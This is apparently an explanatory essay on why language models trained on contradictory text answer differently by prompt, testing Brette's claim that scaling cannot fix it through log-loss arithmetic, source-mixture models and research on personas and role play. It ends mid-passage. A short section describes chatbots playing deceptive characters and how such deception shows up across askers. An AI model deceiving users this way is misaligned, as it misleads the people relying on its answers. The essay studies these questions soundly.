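# Why language models trained on contradictory text answer differently depending on the prompt, and whether scaling resolves the conflict

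## What a language model learns from text that contradicts itself

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the opening of a sentence, it computes the probability of each possible next word. It gets these probabilities from training on an enormous collection of human writing, called its corpus. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around such models.

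A training corpus is contradictory when some of its documents assert a statement and others deny it. Most pages on the shape of the Earth say it is round, for example, but some say it is flat. Medical advice changes from one edition of a handbook to the next, and two encyclopedia articles give different dates for the same event. The neuroscientist Romain Brette uses the example of the Earth's shape in *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*. He argues that a model trained on both claims will answer differently depending on how a user prompts it, and that scaling (more parameters, more data or both) cannot fix this. Whether he is right depends first on what the model learns from the conflicting text, and the mathematics of that is fairly simple.

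### Predicting the next token

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, including punctuation. The name DEEPSEEK may reach a model as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often many billions) that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Very many such adjustments produce a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model as an approximation to the distribution of text in the corpus. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant or a reasoner.

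In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) gives the example of someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was". The person seems to be asking about history, but the base model computes which words most probably follow that sequence, given the statistics of the corpus. "Neil Armstrong" is the most probable continuation because writers usually continue the sentence that way. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) later warned against concluding that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor. His description applies to the bare model at the core, and he thinks richer descriptions become more fitting as engineers build more around it.

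The model itself outputs only probabilities for the next token. A surrounding program produces an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and running the model again. The program can pick the most likely token every time (called temperature zero) or sample tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

The blog post *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* illustrates the difference. A 2016 survey measured Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, at 1,611 metres, but some government websites still give the older figure of 1,622. The blogger prompted GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, with "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is" and inspected the next-token probabilities after the model had produced "1,". The token 611 had a probability of 75.29%, and 622 had 23.68%. A program that always takes the most likely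 token would report the correct height every time, while one that samples would report the outdated height in nearly a quarter of its answers.

### Why the probabilities follow the frequencies

The split between 611 and 622 is expected given the training objective. Suppose the same opening words occur many times in the corpus, followed by some answer P in a fraction q of cases and by the denial of P in the rest. Also suppose that nothing earlier in the text distinguishes the two groups. The model then has to assign P the same probability, p, in every case.

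Training minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, or log loss. At each place the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that really followed. Averaged over all the places, it is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of the loss with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q, zero when p equals q, and positive when p is above q. The loss is therefore smallest when the model gives P the same probability with which P follows in the corpus.

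With q = 0.7 and natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, the numbers come out like this:

| Probability given to P | Loss where the text asserts P | Loss where the text denies P | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 |

A model that puts almost all its probability on the majority answer has a higher average log loss than one that gives both answers even odds. Its loss is a little lower in the 70% of places where the majority answer follows, but much higher in the other 30%. If it gives the majority answer a probability of 1, its average loss is infinite. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls log loss a coverage metric because a model can only reach a low loss by spreading its probability over as much of the reference text as possible, including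 minority answers.

The lowest average loss a model can reach on these contexts is 0.611 nats, the entropy of a 70/30 split. This minimum depends only on q, so neither a thousand times as many parameters nor more documents in the same proportions would change it.

The minimum loss is lower when something in the context separates the cases. Suppose a feature of style divides the places in half, and P follows 95% of the time in one half and 45% in the other. The overall share is still 70%, but a model that uses the feature can set p to 0.95 in the first half and 0.45 in the second, which reduces its average loss to 0.443. If the context revealed perfectly which documents assert P, the loss on this question would fall to zero. The objective that makes a model keep both answers therefore also drives it to learn whatever predicts which one will follow, and the source (the writer, outlet or kind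 of document) is an obvious candidate.

A language model does frequency matching when it gives each answer the probability with which that answer follows the context in the training text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, uses this as an exact baseline. In his main corpora, each mathematical problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a frequency-matching model gives the correct solution a share of exactly 0.500. He also points out that if the wrong half of a corpus is spread over many different answers, the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong one, even though it still has only half the total probability. A program that always picks the most likely answer would then look well informed even though the model was only matching frequencies.

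The derivation is an idealisation. Long contexts rarely recur word for word, so a model has to pool what it learns from similar ones, and nobody can look up q for a real question. Training also doesn't reach the true minimum. Still, there are good reasons to expect a base model to come close to frequency matching. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all outputs above some threshold probability by a common factor. The slope of the loss under that change equals, in size, the gap between the probability the model gives the group and the group's real share of the text. If there is a gap, rescaling would reduce the loss, and training should find it.

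Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on a certain set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Slightly lowering the top answer's probability whenever it is 70% would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often its answers are right, exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce the loss. They assume that training finds these easy improvements. This is plausible and consistent with their experiments, in which nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered quiz and arithmetic questions directly, without writing out their reasoning first.

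In those experiments, an answer was "right" if it matched the reference answer. During training, the only reference is the text that comes next. If three in ten documents in a given context deny that the Earth is round, a model that perfectly matches the text assigns the denial a probability of 30%, and the loss contains no term for the actual shape of the Earth. Kalai and colleagues describe this as "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that base models may reproduce the factual errors in their corpora. The argument applies only to the base model, because post-training that maximises a reward does not have its optimum where the model's probabilities match the text's (p = q).

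Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, come close to testing the derivation directly. They invented 2,000 people and wrote a short biography of each. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography that contradicted the first on one point, such as the university the person attended. They then continued training four small models of roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters on all the biographies. The two conflicting answers occurred equally often, so frequency matching predicts a probability of 0.5 for each.

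The models gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41 (GPT-2 XL), 0.40 and 0.40 (Llama-3.2-1B), 0.34 and 0.35 (OPT-2.7B), and 0.37 and 0.37 (Qwen3-4B). The conflict is probably not the main reason these fall below 0.5, because versions of the same models trained on only one biography per person gave the single answer just 0.60 to 0.66, with the rest going to other tokens. Counting only the probability that went to the two rival answers, the first one's share was between 49% and 51% in all four models. The researchers inserted these conflicts into small models after the main training, so the result is a clean test of the mechanism but weaker evidence of how a large model treats contradictions that occur naturally in its training data.

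### Kinds of contradiction in real text

The loss formula does not depend on why two documents disagree. The reason matters a great deal to anyone who wants a correct answer, and real corpora contain several different kinds of disagreement.

Some contradictions are plain errors. François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dated the creation of the title to 1492, the year of his birth. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, use this case to introduce a search for such conflicts. They drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia. Their software flagged 44 as possibly contradicted elsewhere in the encyclopedia, and human checkers confirmed 23. From this they estimate that about 3.3% of all facts are contradicted, plus or minus 1.7 points,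 and they treat the figure as a lower bound because the software misses some conflicts. In a larger collection of confirmed conflicts, over half concerned numbers, and nearly a quarter were numbers off by one. The rate is presumably higher on the open web, which lacks Wikipedia's editors to remove contradictions.

Other disagreements are unresolved. Scholars still argue over whether one poet composed both the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*, and a corpus that included only one side would misrepresent the state of knowledge. With superseded science, researchers have settled the question but the old documents remain. The recorded height of Mount Bartle Frere, for example, fell by 11 metres because surveyors measured the mountain more accurately. Brette stresses that science routinely produces such text, because new theories contradict the ones they replace.

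Texts can also contradict each other because facts change with time or place. "Tony Blair is the British prime minister" was true in 2000 and false in 2010, and July is a winter month in Sydney and a summer month in London. Fiction adds statements that nobody claimed were true. In the television series *For All Mankind*, the Soviet cosmonaut Alexei Leonov is the first person on the Moon, so a plot summary of the series contradicts histories of the Apollo programme. The difference between a fact about the world and a fact about a story matters to the reader, but what the bare model computes does not reflect it. Shanahan illustrates this with Frodo's return to the Shire in Tolkien's novels.

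Many of these conflicts disappear once the context includes the missing qualification, such as a date, a city or the name of the series, because both statements can then be true. Semnani and colleagues found that their own software sometimes flagged "Alice believes Earth is flat" as inconsistent with a sentence in which Bob believes it is round, although both reports can be true. A plain error is harder to resolve because the wrong date in a table usually looks just like a right one. Nothing in the immediate context lets a model tell them apart, so the lowest loss it can reach does not fall.

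### Three meanings of "inconsistent"

People who call a language model inconsistent may mean that it gives conflicting answers to the same question when the wording changes, even though neither wording favours an answer. Pham and colleagues measured this by phrasing each prompt about their invented people in five ways. Each of the two rival answers was the model's most likely answer for at least one phrasing for 48.6% of the people with GPT-2 XL, and for as many as 68.6% with Llama-3.2-1B. When two answers each have a probability of 40%, a trivial change of wording is enough to reverse their order, whereas it seldom would be if the probabilities were 99% and 1%.

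They may instead mean that the answer changes with a cue, which is anything in the prompt that makes one answer more likely, such as style, speaker, language, place or earlier statements. In the LessWrong post *GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, skybrian (2020) conjectured that if school science books and flat-Earth rants are written in different styles, GPT-3 would seem to hold different beliefs about the Earth depending on which style it was continuing. A commenter asked for a test. By the arithmetic above, a model that follows such a cue is predicting well.

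An irrelevant cue can also make an outdated answer the most likely one. When the blogger asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, for the height of Mount Bartle Frere, the model gave a probability of only 0.7% to the token 622, which is part of the outdated figure 1,622. Putting the sentence "There is $1,622 in my bank account" in front of the question raised that probability to 67.9%.

In the last meaning, a model is inconsistent when it splits its probability between the two answers to a single neutral prompt, one with no cue favouring either, as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did with 75% and 24%. The split can be very uneven. When the blogger asked GPT-4o the plain question 500 times with sampling on, it answered 1,611 metres 494 times and 1,622 metres 6 times. Always choosing the most likely token would have hidden the minority answer, though the model would still have given it some probability.

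In practice a paraphrase and a cue can be hard to tell apart. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the correct height when the blogger asked directly, even after the remark about the bank account, and its answer described 1,622 as an older figure. When he asked for a table of Australian states and their maximum elevations, the table listed 1,622. Perhaps tables in the model's training data tend to contain the old figure, in which case the request for a table acted as a cue. He could not tell whether this was the reason, and it would be difficult for any outsider to determine.

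A language model can divide probability between two contradictory statements without contradicting itself in the logical sense, which would require asserting a statement and also its denial. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of none has said nothing inconsistent. skybrian compares the model to a library, which can hold two books that say opposite things because it only stores them. The probabilities also concern text. A 30% probability on "flat" means that such a passage continues that way three times in ten, not that there is a 30% chance the Earth is flat. A model can therefore give "round" 95% after one prompt and "flat" 95% after another without breaking any rule of probability, since each figure applies only to its own context.

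Each sampled answer presents one version as fact, so separate answers can contradict each other. If a model gives one version 70% of the time and the other 30%, two independent answers to the same prompt conflict 42% of the time, and a set of five includes both versions about 83% of the time. Answers within a single conversation are not independent, because the first becomes part of the context for the second.

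## The view that the contradiction stays whatever the scale

Brette published his argument in December 2025, in a post of a few hundred words that leaves some of the steps unstated. With those filled in, the strongest version goes like this:

1. People who expect scaling to make models reliable assume that a model acquires whatever knowledge is in its corpus. More text then means more knowledge, as long as the model has enough parameters to capture it.
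2. This assumes that the corpus is consistent. If a new document denies what an old one asserts, the corpus now supports both answers.
3. No large corpus is consistent. Web pages contradict each other, and so do scientific publications.
4. A statistical model of contradictory text does not resolve the contradictions. It predicts what writers say, and writers say both things.
5. The prompt therefore determines whether the model produces a statement or its contrary, and either answer comes with the same apparent confidence.
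6. A larger corpus contains the old disputes and probably some new ones, and a larger model reproduces the text more accurately, disputes included. So scaling alone cannot remove the inconsistency.

Brette asserts the conclusion of step 6 without giving a reason for it. For neutral prompts, the arithmetic of log loss supplies one.

### Why science does not supply a consistent corpus

Brette considers it naive to think that training on academic textbooks and leaving out conspiracy theories would resolve the conflict. He thinks this proposal depends on a picture of science close to logical positivism, in which knowledge consists of statements derived directly from observation and whatever follows from them by logic. If that were right, checked statements would never conflict, and adding a book to the corpus would add exactly one book's worth of knowledge. He cites Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos,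 W. V. O. Quine and Hasok Chang against this picture, but doesn't go through their arguments, which differ considerably and don't all support him equally.

Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, describes most research as work within a paradigm, an achievement that for a time gives a scientific community its model problems and solutions. In a revolution, scientists replace one paradigm with another, and Kuhn argues that the two must be incompatible. Scientists look for a new theory when some observations repeatedly fail to fit the old one. A theory that accommodates those observations must make some different predictions, which it could not do if the two theories were logically compatible.

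One of Kuhn's examples shows how a scientific revolution can leave contradictory numbers in the literature. John Dalton's atomic theory required atoms to combine in simple whole-number ratios. Joseph Proust, a fine experimentalist, had compared the oxygen in the two oxides of copper and found a ratio of 1.47 to 1, but the theory predicted 2 to 1. Chemists accepted the theory anyway and took almost another generation to bring the measurements into line. By then, Kuhn writes, even the percentage composition of well-known compounds was different. A corpus that includes chemistry from before and after the change contains both sets of figures.

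Some of these conflicts are not real contradictions. Many philosophers in Kuhn's time denied that Einstein had shown Newton to be wrong, because Einstein's theory implies that Newton's equations are accurate for bodies moving slowly enough. Kuhn insisted that the two theories were incompatible, but admitted that this was a minority view. If the majority was right, some contradictions between old and new science disappear once the text states the conditions under which the old theory holds, just as adding dates reconciles two statements that name different prime ministers.

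*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) argues that statements about the world are tested against experience "only as a corporate body". A failed prediction shows that something in the theory or the background assumptions is wrong, but not which part, and scientists have a lot of latitude in what to give up. Nobody can therefore certify a corpus by testing its sentences one at a time. Quine adds that anyone who re-evaluates one statement must also re-evaluate others logically connected to it. Nothing enforces this on a collection of documents, as the outdated heights of Mount Bartle Frere on government websites show.

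Lakatos held that even successful theories have contradictions. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968–69) says that Newton's theory of gravitation began "submerged in an ocean of counterexamples". Newton's followers protected its central laws, the "hard core", by changing auxiliary assumptions such as the number of planets. Newton's own first model, a single planet moving around a fixed sun, violated his third law of dynamics, so he replaced it with one in which both bodies move around a common centre of gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Imre Lakatos* describes a more extreme case, Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. Lakatos thought the core of that theory was itself inconsistent, but that Bohr was still rational to continue with it while keeping the inconsistency in a temporary "quarantine". He also held, however, that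 science must aim at consistency if it aims at truth.

Chang goes further. According to Kusch (2015) in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, Chang holds that maintaining several incommensurable "systems of practice" in the same discipline helps science progress. These are ways of doing science that lack a common measure. Someone who agrees with Chang would regard a corpus without the rival systems as poorer, even if it were more consistent.

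These sources make a good case that the scientific literature as a whole is inconsistent, but they give less support to Brette's dismissal of textbooks. Kuhn says that textbooks record "the stable outcome of past revolutions", usually address the currently accepted paradigm, and have to be rewritten after each revolution. He also thinks that two paradigms rarely coexist peacefully in a mature science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Thomas Kuhn* notes that normal science, the research between revolutions, looks much like the cumulative picture of science and depends on strong consensus. Current textbooks from one mature field should therefore contradict each other far less than web pages do, or than the books in a library that keeps every old edition. Using only current textbooks would work less well in fields such as psychology, where Kuhn found open disagreement about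 fundamentals.

A more consistent corpus can still be wrong. Kuhn complains that elementary chemistry texts almost always credit Robert Boyle with the concept of a chemical element. Boyle did give a definition close to the modern one, but he was paraphrasing a traditional idea to argue that no such thing exists. A model trained only on the textbooks would presumably repeat the mistake regardless of the prompt. Adding Boyle's book would make the corpus more informative, even though it would also make it less consistent.

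### The argument from indifference to truth

The title of Brette's post says that language models "will always bullshit". In philosophy, the word is Harry Frankfurt's term for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* gives a popular version of the argument. Next-word prediction doesn't check whether the resulting text is true, so the charge applies even when the output happens to be correct.

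A program may have no attitudes at all, so it is odd to accuse it of "indifference". As Fisher (2024) explains, Hicks and his colleagues respond by separating "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which doesn't. They take indifference to mean the absence of any attitude to the truth, so a mindless program can produce the soft kind. Fisher doubts that something without intentions can be a speaker. She avoids the problem by proposing that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without the answer having been assessed for truth or falsity.

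This argument is different from Brette's. If every sentence in the corpus were true, Brette would have no contradictions to point to, but the model would still choose words by their probability, so the charge of indifference would still apply. By Fisher's definition, a program that checks each answer against outside sources before showing it to the user isn't bullshitting, even if its sources are bad. But if those sources disagree, the program may still give opposite answers at different times.

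Brette also accepts the indifference claim. In a companion essay, *No, chatbots are not scientists*, he writes that a language model is about what the database contains, right or wrong, not about truth. But we can infer very little from this indifference about how often a model is right. Fisher notes that writers agree so widely on the capital of France that the most probable answer is also the true one. She also thinks that checking and retrieval could stop a model from bullshitting, though one of her illustrations is only an anecdote. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave her a detailed story about the British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, an event she had never heard of. A month later, ChatGPT answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of the incident, but other users could still get the false story.

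In *Output first*, Wyatt proposes setting aside Frankfurt's approach and judging language models by the quality of their outputs. That seems the better approach for studying contradiction, since anyone can see whether two answers conflict without deciding whether a program can care about truth.

### Does contradictory text make a contradictory model?

Step 2 of the argument requires more than scaling needs, because a contradictory document can still add knowledge. Someone who knows only the outdated height of Mount Bartle Frere and then reads about the 2016 survey has read inconsistent material, but now knows both figures and which one is newer. Scientists also learn from inconsistent text. In the companion essay, Brette says that they learn to back up their claims and to try to resolve apparent contradictions, and they do this with the same literature he calls inconsistent. So contradictory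 input can't be the whole obstacle, and the argument depends on step 4, the claim that a statistical model cannot do what a scientist does with the same text.

Step 4 doesn't follow from the model being statistical. A program that counts how many documents give each answer to a question, and always outputs the most common one, is a simple statistical model of a contradictory corpus. The most common answer may be wrong, but the program gives the same answer however the user words the question.

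Answering each question consistently is still not enough, because answers to different questions can conflict. A nineteenth-century dispute that Lakatos describes can be adapted to show this. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, and blamed the many exceptions on impure samples. Suppose three chemists write about one sample, and each of them is perfectly consistent:

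| | Is the sample pure? | Do all pure elements have whole-number weights? | Does the sample have a whole-number weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemist B | Yes | No | No |
| Chemist C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers contradict each other, because if the general rule were true, a pure sample would have a whole-number weight. No chemist holds this combination of views. Taking the most common answer to every question therefore removes one type of inconsistency but can create another. This supports Brette's suspicion that statistics over text are no substitute for working out which claims fit together, but it doesn't prove that a trained model can only count the answers to each question separately.

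The amount of contradiction also matters. A corpus is inconsistent if it contains even one statement and its denial. In classical logic anything follows from such a pair, but a language model doesn't work by deriving every consequence of its training text. Lakatos seems to have thought that even scientific reasoning can limit the effects of a contradiction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's words, the inconsistency of Bohr's theory does not mean that it "implies that the moon is made of green cheese". Step 3 therefore shows only that some questions have conflicting answers in the corpus. If one document in a thousand denies a statement, and a model matches that frequency, two independent answers to the same neutral prompt will conflict about 0.2% of the time, which is far less instability than the word "always" suggests.

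A model might also represent contradictory claims as positions in a debate. "Atomic weights are whole numbers" and "atomic weights are not whole numbers" cannot both be true, but naming who made each claim turns the contradiction into an accurate description of a disagreement: "Prout claimed that atomic weights are whole numbers, and Jean Stas concluded in 1860 that the idea had no foundation." Encyclopedias, review articles and the discussion sections of papers routinely attribute claims this way, so the training text contains many examples to learn from, along with many arguments about which side is right.

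This answers the claim that contradictory text must produce a contradictory model, but Brette may well still be right in practice. A base model describes both sides only when that is a likely continuation of the prompt, and a flat-Earth pamphlet rarely continues with a fair summary of astronomy. Reports of who said what can also conflict, as the textbooks do about Boyle. Describing a dispute also doesn't settle it. If a user asks for an atomic weight, a model that can only report what Prout and Stas thought has not given the number the user wants.

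### The claims that need evidence

Part of the argument is a valid deduction. A model of any size that matches the frequencies of answers in its corpus will give conflicting answers to a neutral prompt when the corpus is divided on the question. Brette also makes three claims about real models that go beyond this deduction.

He says that the prompt determines the answer. The mathematics gives a reason to expect cues to matter, but it doesn't show how large their effect is in a real model, or whether ordinary differences in wording are enough to reverse an answer. If a model's answer was that the Earth is round both after a textbook page and after a page of flat-Earth writing, his claim would be wrong for that question.

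He also says that merging two confident statements gives "a confident contradiction, not doubt". This plausibly describes the wording, since astronomers and flat-Earthers both write without hedging, and a model that continues either text will probably do the same. But confidence can also mean the probability the model assigns to an answer. A model that gives two answers 50% each is as uncertain between them as it can be, even if every sentence it produces sounds sure. Only measurements can show whether those probabilities are a useful sign of doubt, and whether a model can state that doubt.

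The claim about scale is the hardest to establish by reasoning alone. Frequency matching determines the best prediction only for a given corpus and prompt. A larger corpus may contain the two answers in different proportions, and a larger model may detect cues that a smaller one misses, which could make its answers depend more on the prompt. A useful test would put contested questions to small and large models with neutral prompts. If Brette is right, each answer's probability should stay close to its share of the relevant text. If larger models increasingly favoured the true answer beyond that share, with the text and training method unchanged, he would be wrong. If post-training or retrieval resolved the conflict, that would count against the "always" in his title, but it would not refute his final sentence, which says only that "scaling alone" cannot solve the problem.

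## The view that the model learns who says what

Most contradictions in a corpus are between documents rather than within them, because each text comes from a particular writer and most writers are fairly consistent. An astronomer who calls the Earth round on one page seldom calls it flat a few pages later, and flat-Earth writers are about as consistent. Brette's argument doesn't account for this, because it treats the corpus as one pool of statements that includes both "the Earth is round" and "the Earth is flat."

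Several researchers have argued that a language model learns to infer from the context what kind of source is writing and to predict what that source would say next. On this view, "round" after a textbook page and "flat" after a flat-Earth pamphlet are both correct predictions, because they concern different speakers. These researchers can agree with Brette that the answer depends on the prompt, but they don't think this makes the model a bad predictor.

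### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

The simplest demonstration is in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), which describes an imaginary encyclopedia written by three equally large groups of authors. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and lists ten statements that author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 of these articles, none of which named the author's type, and trained a small neural network to predict them.

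The trained network's articles contradicted each other, as Brette would expect, but each one looked like the work of a single author. Of these articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. Andreas also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to identify the author's type. It was 98% accurate when given the network's state halfway through an article. When he started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

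Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect such a model as a whole to have a belief about a disputed statement, and that only the authors it models have beliefs. His O-type authors also show a limit of the view, since a model that imitates its sources can only be as consistent as they are. These authors believed contradictory things and wrote a third of the training articles, so the network learned to contradict itself within a single article.

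Product reviews are a similar real case, since reviewers disagree about a product but each review usually sticks to one opinion. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 units predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write praise or complaints.

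Larger models can sometimes keep two points of view separate within a passage. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, the model had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, it had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added that this was incorrect. Andreas admits that models often fail at this. His paper opens with a sample in which someone's mother always made her grilled cheese, yet she never ate it before her mother died.

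### The mixture formula

The view can be written as a formula:

P(answer | context) = Σ P(source | context) × P(answer | source)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means adding up over all the sources. For each source, the formula multiplies the probability that this source is writing by the probability that it would give the answer. It assumes that once the source is known, the rest of the context does not affect the answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each source is proportional to its share of the text multiplied by how likely it is to write the words in the context.

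Suppose that flat-Earth writers produce 5% of the text about the shape of the Earth and say "flat" 98% of the time, and that everyone else says it 1% of the time, perhaps in jokes or fiction. If the prompt is neutral, the probability of "flat" is 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%.

Now suppose that the prompt contains a phrase that flat-Earth writers are 200 times likelier to use than other writers. The odds that a flat-Earth writer is speaking were 5 to 95, and the phrase raises them to 1,000 to 95, a probability of about 91%. The probability of "flat" is then 0.913 × 0.98 + 0.087 × 0.01, or about 90%. Weaker and stronger cues give these results:

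| How many times likelier the phrase is from a flat-Earth writer | Probability that a flat-Earth writer is speaking | Probability of "flat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (neutral prompt) | 5% | 6% |
| 5 | 21% | 21% |
| 19.4 | 51% | 50% |
| 50 | 72% | 71% |
| 200 | 91% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 96% |

The most likely answer changes from "round" to "flat" when flat-Earth writers are about 19 times as likely as other writers to use the cue. The ratio has to be that high because other writers outnumber flat-Earth writers by roughly the same factor.

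Several weak cues can together shift the answer as much as one strong cue. If two phrases are each five times likelier to come from flat-Earth writers, and are independent of each other, their combined ratio is 25. One phrase raises the probability of "flat" to 21%, both raise it to 56%, and a third would raise it to 85%. A user could therefore reverse the answer without writing anything that looks like a flat-Earth slogan. Besides style, a web address or the language of the question can also indicate who is writing.

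Training encourages this behaviour, because a model that always identified the source would cut the lowest possible loss on this question from 0.223 nats to 0.058. On a neutral prompt, however, the mixture formula gives the same result as frequency matching, so nothing in it favours the true answer.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a formula of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model. They filled the prompt with up to 128 example exchanges whose answers fitted a persona (here, a cluster of sources with shared features), such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. They then measured the probability that the model would answer a new question as the persona would. As in the flat-Earth example, their equation compares two possibilities, the persona and everything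 else.

As the number of examples grew, the probability followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly around 50%, then levelling off. This shape results when each example adds something to the logarithm of the odds, and near the midpoint a small change to the prompt can reverse the answer. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to part of their data and used it to predict the rest. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. But later examples counted for less than earlier ones, which would not happen if the examples were independent evidence, so the researchers fitted a parameter to allow for this. The result supports the general form of the updating, but it doesn't show that a model gives each cue its correct weight.

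Some effects of the prompt don't fit the formula. For example, the remark about $1,622 in a bank account made GPT-4o favour the outdated height of Mount Bartle Frere. If a change of source explained this, writers who use the old height would have to be at least 300 times more likely than everyone else to make the remark. It is much more plausible that the model copied a number it had just seen. In such cases, the changed answer is not a correct prediction about a different speaker, so Brette's complaint still applies.

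### Simulators and role play

In 2022 a writer using the pseudonym janus proposed calling models of this type "simulators". The blog Astral Codex Ten explains that GPT determines how texts play out in the way that physics determines how events play out. It also repeats janus's story about a user who got a poor answer to a question, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a much better one. According to janus, the first prompt only called for a plausible continuation of a text about the question, while the second called for a text in which something very intelligent answers it. This is one anecdote, but it shows why people who hold this view are reluctant to conclude from a single prompt that a model lacks some knowledge.

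Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a character. They add that the comparison with an actor is partly misleading, because an actor knows in advance which part to play. A model starts with a distribution of characters that fit the conversation so far, which they call a superposition, and each new line rules some characters out.

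They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it from yes-or-no answers. A human player would choose an object at the start, but the chatbot, unless it has somewhere to write down a choice, only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one that fits. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, a model that answers a neutral question with "round" has not settled on an astronomer beforehand, and regenerating the answer would sometimes produce a flat-Earther's answer instead.

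The role-play account also distinguishes three ways in which a chatbot can say something false. It may be making things up, and then its replies vary widely when the answer is regenerated many times. It may be playing an honest character with wrong information, and then its replies hardly vary. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, which says that France are the champions, as a well-informed person would have said in 2018. Or it may be playing a deceptive character. Those replies may be stable too, but the deception tends to become apparent when people with different knowledge ask the same question, because the character has to tell them different things.

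This test is less useful for contradictory text than it seems. A model that follows the mixture formula will nearly always say "flat" after a flat-Earth pamphlet and "round" after a textbook. Its answers are stable within each context but change between contexts, which is the same pattern used to detect deception. A model that imitates a sincere flat-Earther after one prompt and a sincere astronomer after another would therefore look like it was lying.

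Shanahan and colleagues go further than Andreas in denying that the model has any view of its own. They write that a base model has no "true authentic voice" and that it is role play "all the way down". They limit this claim to base models and say it is unclear how well the account applies after further training.

### Does anything lie beneath the roles?

The most developed current version of this view is *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They trace the basic idea to Andreas, janus, Shanahan and others. They argue that a model learns to simulate many personas during pretraining, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In some of their evidence, the model seems to infer a source from a cue. For example, when researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also began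 to state that the United States has 38 states, which was correct for part of the nineteenth century, when people used such names.

If a model is nothing but its roles, then when it plays Aristotle it should treat his errors as it treats facts. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. They trained Llama 3.3, a chat model with 70 billion parameters, on 300 in-character answers for each character. The trained models answered questions about their identity in character 98% of the time. The researchers then scored statements with a probe that separates true from false, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1. Scores for falsehoods that the character would have believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether carries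 light, rose by only 0.05.

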